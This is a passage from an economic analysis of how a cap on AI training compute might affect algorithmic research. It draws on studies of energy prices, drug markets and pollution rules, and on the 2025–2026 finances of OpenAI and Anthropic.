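The oil shocks of the 1970s made appliances and factories more expensive to run without making people want cool rooms or hot water any less, so they show the scarcity effect with little interference from lost demand.

Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1999), used the price, capacity and energy use of models listed in Sears catalogues. Their data covered 735 room air conditioners from 1958 to 1993, 275 central air conditioners from 1967 to 1988 and 415 gas water heaters from 1962 to 1993. For each year they estimated what it cost to make an appliance with a given capacity and energy use. They counted a fall in that cost as a faster overall rate of innovation if it was the same for every model, and as a change in the direction of innovation if it was larger for models that used little energy.

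Energy prices had no significant effect on the overall rate of innovation. They did change its direction for both types of air conditioner, where energy-saving models became relatively cheaper to build, but not for water heaters. This is some evidence against the idea that a scarce input makes an industry more inventive in general.

The researchers then calculated how efficient the models on sale would have been if energy prices had stayed at their 1973 level.

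| Appliance | Rise in efficiency from 1973 | Part due to energy prices | Part due to neither prices nor efficiency standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room air conditioners (to 1993) | 29.7% | 8.2 points | 12.7 points |
| Central air conditioners (to 1988) | 58.9% | 16.1 points | 36.8 points |
| Gas water heaters (to 1993) | 11.2% | 5.1 points | −1.1 points |

Prices therefore account for between a quarter and a half of the gains. That share includes manufacturers selling more of the efficient models they already knew how to make, which isn't invention. For both types of air conditioner, more of the gain came from progress that would have happened anyway than from prices.

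In 1975, a 10% cut in energy use added about 4% to the cost of making a room air conditioner, 12% for a central one and 40% for a gas water heater. Water heaters improved least, even though gas prices rose 69% over the two decades and electricity prices only 24%. Scarcity of an input seems to lead to savings where they are cheap to find. For AI, this makes the last step of the scarcity chain, whether enough good ideas are left, at least as important as the amount of funding.

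Manufacturers responded slowly to energy prices. Newell and colleagues allowed three years for a change in these prices to affect the technology, because redesigning a product line takes about that long. For room air conditioners and water heaters, prices had little effect on the models offered until labels showed buyers how much energy each one used. An AI company already knows its compute bill and can change a training recipe in weeks, so it could respond much faster.

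Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents on energy technologies from 1970 to 1994 to measure invention. The first oil shock had an almost immediate effect. Successful applications for solar energy patents rose from 10 in 1972 to 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. Across 11 technologies, Popp found a long-run elasticity of 0.354, so energy prices that stay 10% higher lead to about 3.5% more energy patenting. His estimates imply that half of this effect occurs in just under four years.

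Popp measures energy patents as a percentage of all patents to remove the effect of changes in patent law. His elasticity therefore measures a shift in research between energy and other fields, and we can't tell from it whether total research rose. For an AI company, it is relevant to the share of the budget that goes to efficiency research, but not to the size of the budget.

Patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s, before energy prices peaked in 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns. He judged how useful existing knowledge was to later inventors by how often later patents cited earlier ones, and found that newer energy patents were less likely to be cited than older ones. When he replaced this measure with a time trend, the estimated effect of prices became negative, so the elasticity depends a good deal on how one accounts for the supply of ideas.

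Some of the early patents may not have needed new research. In the 1999 working paper, Popp found that patents for new sources of energy, such as solar power, responded to the current year's prices but not to the previous year's. He thinks inventors took existing ideas "off the shelf" once high prices made them worth selling. AI laboratories could do the same with any methods they had neglected while they could use bigger training runs. Efficiency would then improve quickly at first and more slowly afterwards, even if research funding stayed the same.

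Ley, Stucki and Woerter found a similar change in the direction of research in 30 years of data on industries in 18 rich countries. When energy prices had been 10% higher over the previous five years, industries produced 3.4% more green patents, and the ratio of green to other patents rose by 4.8%. Together, these figures imply that other patents fell by about 1.3%, though this is a rough estimate because the two figures come from separate calculations. Since most patents aren't green, total patenting may have fallen slightly.

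Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, found the same pattern in the car industry, using patents from 80 countries over several decades. Companies that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less internal-combustion technology. They also tended to stay with the technology they had worked on before. If AI laboratories are as attached to large-scale training as carmakers were to the combustion engine, switching could take years, though a cap that forbids the old approach gives a stronger push than higher fuel prices.

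The evidence on whether energy research replaced other research is mixed. Popp and Newell compared companies' energy patents with their other patents. Alternative-energy companies patented less in other fields when they did more energy research, but carmakers did not. In a climate model, Popp assumes that half of any new energy research displaces other research, based on American companies' spending from 1972 to 1998. If a cap caused such displacement inside an AI company, researchers who had been preparing larger training runs would move to efficiency. This is the scarcity effect, and it would speed up algorithmic progress without increasing the company's total research.

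Investors can also rush into a field and then pull their money out. *Innovation and Entrepreneurship in the Energy Sector* documents a decline in energy start-ups since about 2010 and finds some evidence that investors had put too much into clean energy. High-tech energy start-ups were more likely than others to attract venture capital but didn't necessarily do better. Possible reasons for the fall in innovation include cheap gas from hydraulic fracturing, diminishing returns and the end of a bubble.

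### Larger and smaller markets for medicines

Research on medicines gives the cleanest evidence on expected sales, because the number of patients can change without any change in what research costs.

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American population to estimate how market size affects the number of new drugs. As the baby-boom generation grew older, the market for drugs that young people take shrank relative to the market for drugs that middle-aged people take, a change drug companies had no influence over. Acemoglu and Linn estimated that a 1% larger potential market for a category of drugs led to about 4% to 6% more new drugs in it. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker response, with a 1% larger market leading to about 0.23% more new drugs.

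If a cap halved the expected sales of AI, research would fall by about 15% if its elasticity with respect to sales were 0.23, and by half if the elasticity were 1. Acemoglu and Linn's range probably can't apply to a whole industry, because they compared categories of drugs with one another. When one category grows, companies can move researchers into it from the others, which they can't do if the market for everything they sell shrinks at once.

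Amy Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three American policies that made some vaccines more profitable: a recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine; coverage of flu vaccines by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people; and protection from lawsuits for makers of childhood vaccines. New clinical trials for vaccines against the affected diseases rose about 2.5-fold. She estimated that each extra dollar of yearly revenue led companies to spend about 6 cents more a year on vaccine research.

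The increase came in trials on people, the late stage of development, and she found no comparable rise in earlier research. Companies seem to have tested vaccines they had already discovered, much as Popp's inventors used energy technologies that already existed. The money quickly increased development, but it is less clear that it produced new ideas. Conversely, AI companies that expect lower sales might first cancel the costly work of turning known methods into products.

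Both papers deal mostly with markets that grew, or grew relative to others, whereas a cap would shrink a market. Price controls are a closer comparison. When the US Congress was considering letting Medicare negotiate drug prices, Philipson and Durie (2021), at the University of Chicago, predicted that negotiation would cut spending on drug research by 18.5% by 2039 and lead to 135 fewer new drugs. They multiplied a fall in revenue of about 12% by an elasticity of about 1.5 from earlier studies.

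The Congressional Budget Office expected the 2022 law to prevent only about 1% of new drugs over 30 years. The law differed somewhat from the bill Philipson and Durie had analysed, but much of the gap between the two forecasts comes from how strongly each expected research to respond to revenue. Philipson and Durie's elasticity is more than six times that of Dubois and colleagues, so their forecast is near the upper end of the evidence.

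Lost revenue takes a long time to reduce the number of new drugs. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office simulated a policy that cut expected returns on the most profitable fifth of drugs by 15% to 25%. The number of new drugs fell by 0.5% in the first decade and by 8% in the third, because drugs already in late trials are usually worth finishing. An AI training project lasts months, so the delay would be far shorter, and a cap could slow algorithmic progress within a year or two of the fall in funding.

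The drug studies measure the size of the research budget, whereas the energy studies measure how companies divide it. The drug studies provide little evidence about scarcity, because a shrinking market for a drug doesn't make anything in the laboratory more valuable to save.

### Legal limits

Pollution laws resemble a training cap more closely than a price rise does, because they also cap a quantity. The evidence suggests that the details of the law determine what companies research.

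Before 1990, the United States required most new coal power stations to install scrubbers, devices that clean the exhaust gas, and to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide. The 1990 Clean Air Act instead capped total emissions and let companies trade permits. Popp found that inventors produced more scrubber patents under the older rule, but only to make scrubbers cheaper to run. Nobody earned anything for removing more than 90%, and removal didn't improve. After 1990 there were fewer patents, but the new knowledge created each year raised removal by 1.71%.

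Popp suggests the number was lower because a rule that requires scrubbers gives every company a reason to improve them, whereas a company under a cap can also burn cleaner coal or buy permits from another company.

Margaret Taylor (2012), in *Innovation under Cap-and-Trade Programs*, found a similar decline across a wider range of technologies under the American trading programmes for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Commercial invention in pollution control peaked before each programme was set up and reached its lowest point a few years after trading began. Permits cost much less than analysts had expected. Companies found cheap ways to comply and saved their spare permits, which left inventors with a smaller market than they had planned for.

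Unlike a permit system, a cap on each training run wouldn't let a company buy permission to exceed it, so cheap permits couldn't remove the pressure to innovate. But Taylor's result suggests that research could still surge before a cap takes effect and fall afterwards if companies discover cheap ways around it. The most obvious way is to use more inference compute. If a company could recover most of the lost ability that way, it would have less need for new training methods.

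The European evidence is more favourable to the scarcity effect. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, studied the EU's carbon market, which began in 2005 and covers industrial sites above a certain size. The size rule left out many companies that were otherwise similar to the regulated ones, so the researchers could compare the two groups. Regulated companies produced up to 10% more low-carbon patents and their other patenting didn't fall, so their total research rose, at least as measured by patents. These companies held only a small part of Europe's low-carbon patents, so the market raised the European total of such patents by just under 1%.

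These companies could pass much of the cost on to customers, who needed electricity, steel and cement as much as before. A cap on training would make future AI models less useful to buyers, so an AI company could not recover the loss by charging more for the same product.

Popp also reports a study of American industries by Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in which a 10% rise in spending on pollution control was associated with a rise of about 1.5% in research spending but no increase in patents. Regulation may raise research budgets without producing more inventions, perhaps because the extra research goes into meeting the rules.

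Limits on research itself are rarer, but in August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. Scientists could still use private money to work on new lines. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted how often papers by American and foreign scientists built on the key discoveries, and compared the counts with those in a similar field the policy did not affect. American research fell 35% to 40% below the expected level.

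The shortfall in stem cell research was mostly in 2001 to 2003 and then shrank. Scientists at leading American universities and those who worked with foreign partners led the recovery. Stem cells still promised important treatments, so both groups had a reason to look for other funding and to work with other countries. An international cap on training would rule out turning to other countries, but not to private funding. The case also shows that a restriction can reduce research for a couple of years without any loss of sales, because scientists need time to replace equipment, cells and colleagues. A fall in algorithmic progress soon after a cap would therefore be poor evidence that lost revenue was the cause.

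### When the market and the input shrink together

Few of these industries lost sales because an input was scarce. The cotton mills came closest, but separate companies made their machines. For AI, evidence on the two effects of a cap has to come from separate studies of energy and drugs. Popp's energy elasticity describes how the share of research devoted to saving an input responds to the value of saving it, and the drug elasticities describe how the research budget responds to expected sales.

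If a cap doubles what an AI company gains by saving a unit of compute, Popp's elasticity of 0.354 implies that the share of its budget going to efficiency research rises by 28%. The table shows how funding for that research changes if the cap also halves the company's expected revenue, for three ways the budget might respond.

| Elasticity of research budget to revenue | Efficiency research when revenue halves | Loss of revenue that exactly cancels the 28% |
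|---|---|---|
| 0.23 (Dubois and colleagues) | rises 9% | 66% |
| 1 (budget proportional to revenue) | falls 36% | 22% |
| 1.5 (Philipson and Durie) | falls 55% | 15% |

With the lowest estimate, the scarcity effect outweighs even a severe loss of sales. If the budget falls in proportion to revenue, losing a little over a fifth of revenue is enough to reduce efficiency research.

The calculation extends the energy result beyond the range of the data. In Newell and colleagues' data, real electricity prices never rose more than about 35% above their lowest level, and gas prices never more than about 85%. A strict cap could raise the value of saving compute tenfold, which would increase the share by a factor of about 2.3 if the elasticity held. It might not hold, because inventors run out of easy savings, as they seem to have done in the late 1970s. On the other hand, AI researchers can switch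 projects faster than engineers can redesign an air conditioner, and many people already work on efficiency research.

The drug elasticities could be too high or too low for AI. They could be too high because an AI company that stops improving can lose its customers within months, which gives it a reason to protect research when sales fall, while a drug company that stops research still earns money from its patents for years. They could be too low because drug companies mostly pay for research out of profits, and an AI company that lost its investors might have to cut its budget by much more than the table assumes.

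The two effects may also occur at different times. Energy inventors and vaccine makers first used ideas they already had, and the mills' suppliers modified old machines before designing new ones. An AI company could do the same within months of a cap, using money it had already raised. If its investors then gave less in the next funding round, research would shrink after the quickest gains had been made. Algorithmic progress measured in the first year could therefore make it look as if the cap had sped up research, because the cut in funding would not yet have happened.

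## Company accounts: what pays for algorithmic research now

How soon a cap would cut research funding depends on who pays for the research now. At OpenAI, most of the money comes from investors. At Anthropic, customers' payments now cover the costs, and Google and Meta can draw on their advertising profits. The same cap could reduce one laboratory's budget at its next fundraising round but not affect another's for years.

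### Revenue and research spending

OpenAI is private, but its audited figures for 2024 and 2025 leaked in June 2026. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, revenue rose from $3.7 billion to $13.07 billion, while spending on research and development, which exceeded revenue in both years, rose from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) reports that OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were about $34 billion, including nearly $6 billion for sales and marketing.

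The 2026 figures are less complete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) puts the operating loss for the same quarter at $10.9 billion, so costs were about $20.9 billion, excluding the shares OpenAI gives its staff.

Anthropic disclosed far more in October 2026, when it filed an S-1, the prospectus required in the United States before a company sells shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the expense for the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.286 billion. For the third quarter, Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts compute spending at $9.863 billion and revenue at 1.72 times that, or about $17 billion. Both compute figures combine spending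 on chips that answer customers' requests with spending on chips that researchers use.

| Company and period | Revenue ($ billion) | Spending ($ billion) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3.7 | 7.81 on research and development | Leaked audited accounts |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.07 | 19.18 on research and development | Leaked audited accounts |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | 10 | 20.9 on everything except stock pay | Press reports; costs are revenue plus loss |
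| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.5 | 4.1 on research compute | Epoch AI's estimate from press reports |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 16.29 | 8.95 on all compute | Company filing |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | about 17 | 9.86 on all compute | Company figures, from Sacra |

The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable because Anthropic counts everything customers pay through cloud companies such as Amazon and records the cloud company's share as an expense, while OpenAI counts only the part it keeps.

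Google and Meta are harder to study because AI research is a small part of their business. Alphabet, Google's parent, took in more than $400 billion in 2025 and Meta about $200 billion, mostly from advertising, and neither publishes what it spends on algorithmic research. Epoch AI estimates the compute available to their laboratories, but only within wide ranges.

### How the research money divides

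A cap on each training run would stop spending on the largest runs, which seem to take a small share of research money. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million paid for the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to scaling experiments, basic research, synthetic data (training text that AI models write) and other work. Epoch has since found the same pattern at other laboratories.

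The $500 million is Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or published between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It leaves out earlier test runs and would also leave out a large run for a model that never came out, since both count as experiments. Some of those runs would also exceed a low cap, so 10% is probably an underestimate of what a cap would forbid.

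Epoch AI's estimates and the leaked accounts together give a rough division of OpenAI's whole research budget. For 2025, the division is based on Epoch's projection of about $9 billion for research compute and the assumption that final training runs again took a tenth of that compute spending.

| OpenAI's research budget ($ billion) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs (estimated) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
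| Other research compute (estimated) | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Staff, data and everything else (the remainder) | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| Total (leaked accounts) | 7.8 | 19.2 |

If the 2025 projection was too low, the last category is too large. Even so, final training runs took about 6% of the budget in 2024 and perhaps 5% in 2025.

Epoch AI has also broken down the expenses of three other companies. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their costs when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax spent 45% of its expenses on research compute and 15% on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent 59% on research compute and 23% on staff in the first half of that year. For Anthropic, Epoch estimated from press reports that research compute made up 42% of 2025 expenses, inference 28%, and staff and everything else 30%.

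AI agents now take a noticeable part of the money. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices. That is $600,000 a year per researcher over 250 working days, though OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that this spending doesn't show what return OpenAI gets on each dollar. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors, which would add up to $120,000 a year. All of this spending is on inference, so a company could put the money it saved on training into more agents.

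### Customers, investors and parent companies

OpenAI's costs other than research came to about $14.8 billion in 2025, more than its customers paid. In accounting terms, investors therefore covered all of the research, though some of the cost was pay in shares, which takes no cash. The position improved in 2026, when customers paid for about 48% of all costs in the third quarter, but investors still supplied the rest.

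In March 2026 OpenAI closed a $122 billion sale of shares to backers including Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to The Statesman's *Explained*. Sacra reports that the company projected it would spend $278 billion more than it took in from 2026 to 2030, so the March sale covers less than half of that gap.

Anthropic's operations, by contrast, produced $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, after using up $1.5 billion in the same months of 2025, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that is an accounting charge on convertible notes (loans that the lender can turn into shares), which had become more valuable as the company did. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised in its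 history. Customers have therefore, in effect, paid for nearly all of its research so far.

Anthropic's revenue is fairly concentrated. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic for users.

Share sales depend most on the promise of better models. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic was aiming for a value of $1.4 trillion when it lists. Sacra's figures put its adjusted profit margin at 15% in the third quarter, or about $10 billion in profit a year. (Mowshowitz quotes an earlier report of 11%.) At that rate, the company would need nearly 140 years to earn what investors would be paying for it. Investors are paying for expected growth, which they have reason to think depends on research. Mowshowitz reads the filing's core business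 plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI takes over the work of improving AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

OpenAI's investors also seem to care more about the future than about current sales. In October the company put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. In November it was still raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

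Epoch AI expects investors to fund increases in compute of perhaps tenfold at a time, waiting after each to see what the new models earn before paying for the next. A cap would rule out the next increase, so investors would have to judge AI companies by the models already on sale. The revenue effect should be weakest at Google and Meta, whose managers can pay for research out of advertising revenue, even if AI sales disappoint, for as long as shareholders tolerate it.

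### How much revenue depends on better models

Revenue would suffer most if the frontier froze and no company could sell anything more capable than today's best model. Only a cap that falls at the ratchet rate would cause this, and a fixed cap might cost companies little. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, its 2025 flagship, with less compute than GPT-4.5, partly because it was in a hurry and had found gains in the later stages of training. OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5-fold that year, so a cap just above GPT-4.5's training compute would have done little harm to its sales.

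Companies sell mostly recent models, as the rapid turnover on OpenRouter showed. Customers usually leave a model for a better one, often from the same company, and under a frozen frontier they would have nothing better to move to. The turnover is therefore evidence that customers care about quality, but not that they would stop paying for a model because it was old.

The third quarter of 2026 is a better test of what happens when a company's models fall behind. Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled between the first quarter and the second. Then, in Mowshowitz's account, users disliked several of its new models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, and growth slowed to 45%. OpenAI's growth rose to nearly 50%, which The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes partly to demand for its newer models. OpenAI had also cut its prices sharply, and some people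 blame the summer for Anthropic's slowdown. If a company can still grow by almost half in a quarter when its models have lost ground, revenue might suffer even less if every company's models stopped improving at once.

A rough estimate of the loss starts from the two companies' revenue in that quarter, $27 billion, or $108 billion a year. Let G be the factor by which investors expect this to grow over the next year, and m the share of growth that comes from better models. (The rest comes from customers adopting what already exists.) If the two sources multiply each other, revenue with a frozen frontier grows by

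G^(1−m).

OpenAI's revenue almost tripled over the past year, so I take G as 2.5, which puts the revenue investors expected at $270 billion. A possible proxy for m is Caoui's finding that smarter models accounted for 61% of the average user's gain, though this measures what AI is worth to people, not what they pay. With m at 0.61, revenue grows 1.43-fold to about $154 billion, 43% below expectations. If only 30% of growth came from better models, revenue would reach about $205 billion, 24% below expectations.

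So the industry could lose between a quarter and two fifths of its expected revenue in the first year and still take in far more than it does now. The shortfall against expectations would still matter to researchers at a company like OpenAI, which has based its spending on expected revenue. A company that had budgeted for current sales would be little affected. The shortfall would also widen each year, because adoption eventually stops growing.

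### Would the money hold up?

A frozen frontier would help a company's finances in some ways. The company could earn money from a model for years instead of months, so each training run would pay back more, and customers would have time to build products around the model. Harrison Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note from the research firm PitchBook, argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within 6 to 12 months but that the cost of switching to another supplier lasts. Anthropic's third-quarter results fit this reasonably well.

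The freed chips could also serve some unmet demand. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute at higher prices, which Sacra reports as the main cause of its lower margin. It would probably not have done this if it had spare chips. The Information's *Why Compute Needs a Big Down Payment* describes a start-up, Instinct, that was trying to raise $1 billion because it was short of capacity.

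A cap on training runs would free few chips. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, which Epoch calls roughly triple the 2025 figure, so OpenAI spent about $17 billion in 2025. If $9 billion went to research, $8 billion was left for serving customers. Shifting the $0.9 billion spent on final training runs to customers would have allowed 11% more sales, if buyers were waiting at the same price. This one-time gain is small next to a shortfall of 24% to 43%.

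Some buyers may not be waiting for more chips. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies balking at the cost of AI. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that for many the value "didn't arrive", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". If current models disappoint these customers, they won't buy more just because chips are available.

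The bigger danger is competition. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Companies have made up for these falls by releasing better models that they can charge more for. If the frontier were frozen, they would have to sell the same ability as everyone else. Epoch AI expects any frontier ability to be available in less than a year in open models, which anyone can download and run, and concludes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of ability.

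Cheaper AI doesn't have to reduce revenue, since customers buy more of it. Anthropic's third quarter can illustrate the effect on profit. The example assumes that half of the company's compute bill, $4.9 billion, went to serving customers, that its other costs stay the same, and that usage rises by 1.1% for each 1% fall in price, close to the short-run estimate from Demirer and colleagues.

| Price | Revenue ($ billion) | Cost of serving customers ($ billion) | Adjusted profit ($ billion) |
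|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.0 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 30% lower | 17.6 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% lower | 18.2 | 10.6 | −1.9 |

Revenue goes up in both cases, but the money for research disappears because the company has to run many more chips for the same income. This assumes that the cost of serving each request doesn't change. If that cost also fell by half, profit would rise slightly. Under a cap, research on cheaper inference may therefore protect a company's budget best, because it improves the margin even when the models get no better. Only some of those savings would carry over to training.

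### Chips that companies can't give back

If income does fall, the effect on research depends on whether managers cut chips or researchers, and their contracts make chips difficult to cut. In *'We must pay Google the difference'*, Cristian Dina (2026) counts $518 billion of compute that Anthropic has promised to buy and largely can't cancel. A month later, Mowshowitz put the total at about $800 billion. One contract, with SpaceX, costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 (Quartz, 2026).

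These promises work much like debt, and at $800 billion they equal about 12 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate. If payments were spread evenly over ten years, they would cost $80 billion a year, more than the company's current revenue of $68 billion a year. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing almost as fast, at threefold a year. These plans make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

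A company in this position could try to rent its spare chips to others. Benedict Evans (2026), a technology analyst, notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, already rents chips to Anthropic, and that Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta would do the same if it had bought too much capacity. But Evans adds that xAI had chips to spare because its own models had disappointed, while demand elsewhere was strong. If AI in general needed less capacity, everyone would try to rent out chips at once, and the price would collapse. An international cap could produce something like that, at least for the largest clusters.

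Researchers could use the unrented chips for experiments, as they already do when demand falls short, but the contracts for those chips make the eventual budget cut worse. A company that can't reduce its chip payments has to cut the spending it can still control, mainly on people, data and new projects.

### What researchers earn and whether they would leave

Pay for the best-known researchers has become very high. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he had an interest in making a rival look desperate. Company accounts are a better guide to typical pay. OpenAI's stock pay reached $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on *The Wall Street Journal*. At that rate, stock pay would be $10.4 billion a year, or about $2.1 million per employee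 if the company has 5,000 employees and $1 million if it has 10,000.

Anthropic's average stock pay can be estimated from its accounts. Its adjusted profit in the third quarter was about $2.5 billion and its operating loss was $567 million. The $3.1 billion difference is stock pay and charitable contributions, including about $2 billion to match employees' donations. That leaves at most $1.1 billion of stock pay for the 5,300 people who worked there at the end of September, or up to about $830,000 each a year on top of salary. This average includes sales staff and lawyers, and researchers probably get more.

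MIRI's draft treaty estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of people do this research. If 10,000 of them cost $1 million each per year, the total is $10 billion a year, about 9% of OpenAI and Anthropic's current combined revenue and a fifth of what OpenAI alone plans to spend on compute in 2026. Even if the industry stopped growing, it could still afford all of them, and dismissing them would save relatively little.

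Their pay could still fall a long way. Much of it is in shares, so a lower share price cuts it without any decision by the company. Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year and could earn $400,000 as a senior engineer elsewhere. Pay can then fall by up to 60% before leaving makes financial sense. The extra $600,000 exists because a few rich companies are bidding for the same people. A cap that binds everywhere would affect all these companies at once, so a researcher whose pay fell at one laboratory couldn't simply move to another.

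So a moderate fall in pay should mostly remove the premium and leave the researchers in place, as in the case from economic theory where headcount stays the same and pay adjusts. But a researcher who is already rich may retire or start a company, and one who came to work on the largest models may lose interest when nobody can build them. Employees also stay for reasons other than pay. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that many employees joined for its safety mission and might leave if they came to think the company wasn't living up to it.

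A smaller pay premium would reduce the number of new researchers only some time after the cap, because students choose a field partly by what it pays and a doctorate takes years. By then AI agents might be doing much of the work. Agents already cost $600,000 a year for each researcher, which is comparable to the stock pay of an average employee, and a company short of money could cut that spending within days. If lower revenue quickly affects any part of a research budget, it will probably be the spending on agents.

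### The break-even rule applied to OpenAI

The break-even rule compares the share of a research budget that a cap frees with the share that lost income takes away. OpenAI in 2025 is the best test case because its accounts and an estimate of its training runs are both available. The calculation needs five assumptions.

1. The research budget was $19.18 billion, as in the leaked accounts.
2. Research compute was $9 billion of that, as Epoch projected.
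3. Runs that the cap would forbid took 10% of research compute, or $0.9 billion, and the smaller runs that replaced them would have cost almost nothing.
4. OpenAI could have spent the $0.9 billion on other research instead.
5. Every dollar of lost income would have come out of research, with no savings elsewhere and no use of cash reserves.

The cap then frees 4.7% of the budget. A 6.9% fall in revenue, which was $13.07 billion, would cancel that gain. So would a 4.3% fall in funding from investors, who covered roughly $21 billion of the year's costs.

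The third assumption is the weakest, because a low cap would also forbid some large experiments. The table shows how the result changes.

| Share of research compute in forbidden runs | Share of research budget freed | Loss of revenue that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7% | 6.9% |
| 30% | 14.1% | 20.7% |
| 50% | 23.5% | 34.4% |

The estimated loss from a frozen frontier, 24% to 43%, is larger than the break-even point in the first two rows and overlaps with it in the third. But in the third row, half of the company's research compute was going into runs the cap would have banned, so the cap would have disrupted the research itself as well as changing its funding.

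If OpenAI's revenue were 30% lower, its research budget would fall by $3.9 billion, or 20%. Efficiency research would then need a share of the budget about 26% larger to keep its funding level. Popp's energy elasticity implied a rise of 28% if the cap doubled the value of saving compute, so on these numbers the scarcity and revenue effects would nearly cancel. If investors also cut their contribution by a tenth, the budget would fall by 31% and the share would have to rise by about 46%, well above the 28% implied by Popp's elasticity.

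The fifth assumption is too harsh for a company with savings, and Anthropic has $131 billion. If its revenue fell by 30% from the third quarter's level and its costs stayed the same, it would lose about $2.5 billion a quarter, which it could cover for more than a decade without cutting research. But if its compute bill had meanwhile doubled to $80 billion a year, as its contracts might require, it would lose about $12.6 billion a quarter and its savings would last two and a half years.

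## How investors reacted to calls for a slowdown in 2026

A laboratory with savings can get through a few bad years, but after that its research budget depends on how much investors expect AI to earn. In September 2026, investors had to estimate quickly how much slower progress would cost, because the heads of the largest AI companies had asked for a slowdown.

### The call and the fall in chip shares

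On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must slow their improvement of AI models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that support came within hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed that companies should pace frontier development, and that evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct. In an interview released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026.

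On Monday 14 September, Nvidia fell 3.4% and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, fell 2%, according to Choe's Associated Press report, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026). SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% in Tokyo. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell only 0.5%, and more of its members rose than fell. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which follows chip companies, fell 5.86%, and every company in it lost value, according to 金融界's *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (2026). Chip and AI hardware companies worldwide lost more than $500 billion in value, according to 樊's *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒，AI“刹车”风暴如何演绎* (2026).

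That is a lot of money, but chip shares were already very volatile. Reuters' *US listed chipmakers' slump erases $1.3 trillion in stock market value* (2026) describes a much worse day in June, and Fortune (2026) reports that shares in the memory-chip maker Micron fell 29% over July. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Intel Leads Semiconductor Selloff as Philadelphia Index Falls More Than 7%* (2026) cover two more bad days in October.

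| Date in 2026 | Fall in the chip index | News at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 10.3% | Weak results from the chipmaker Broadcom |
| 14 September | 5.9% | Call for a slowdown; OpenAI postpones its share sale |
| 15 October | 3.6% (early trading) | Investors sell the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips |
| 30 October | more than 7% (late morning) | Intel's shares fall 28% |

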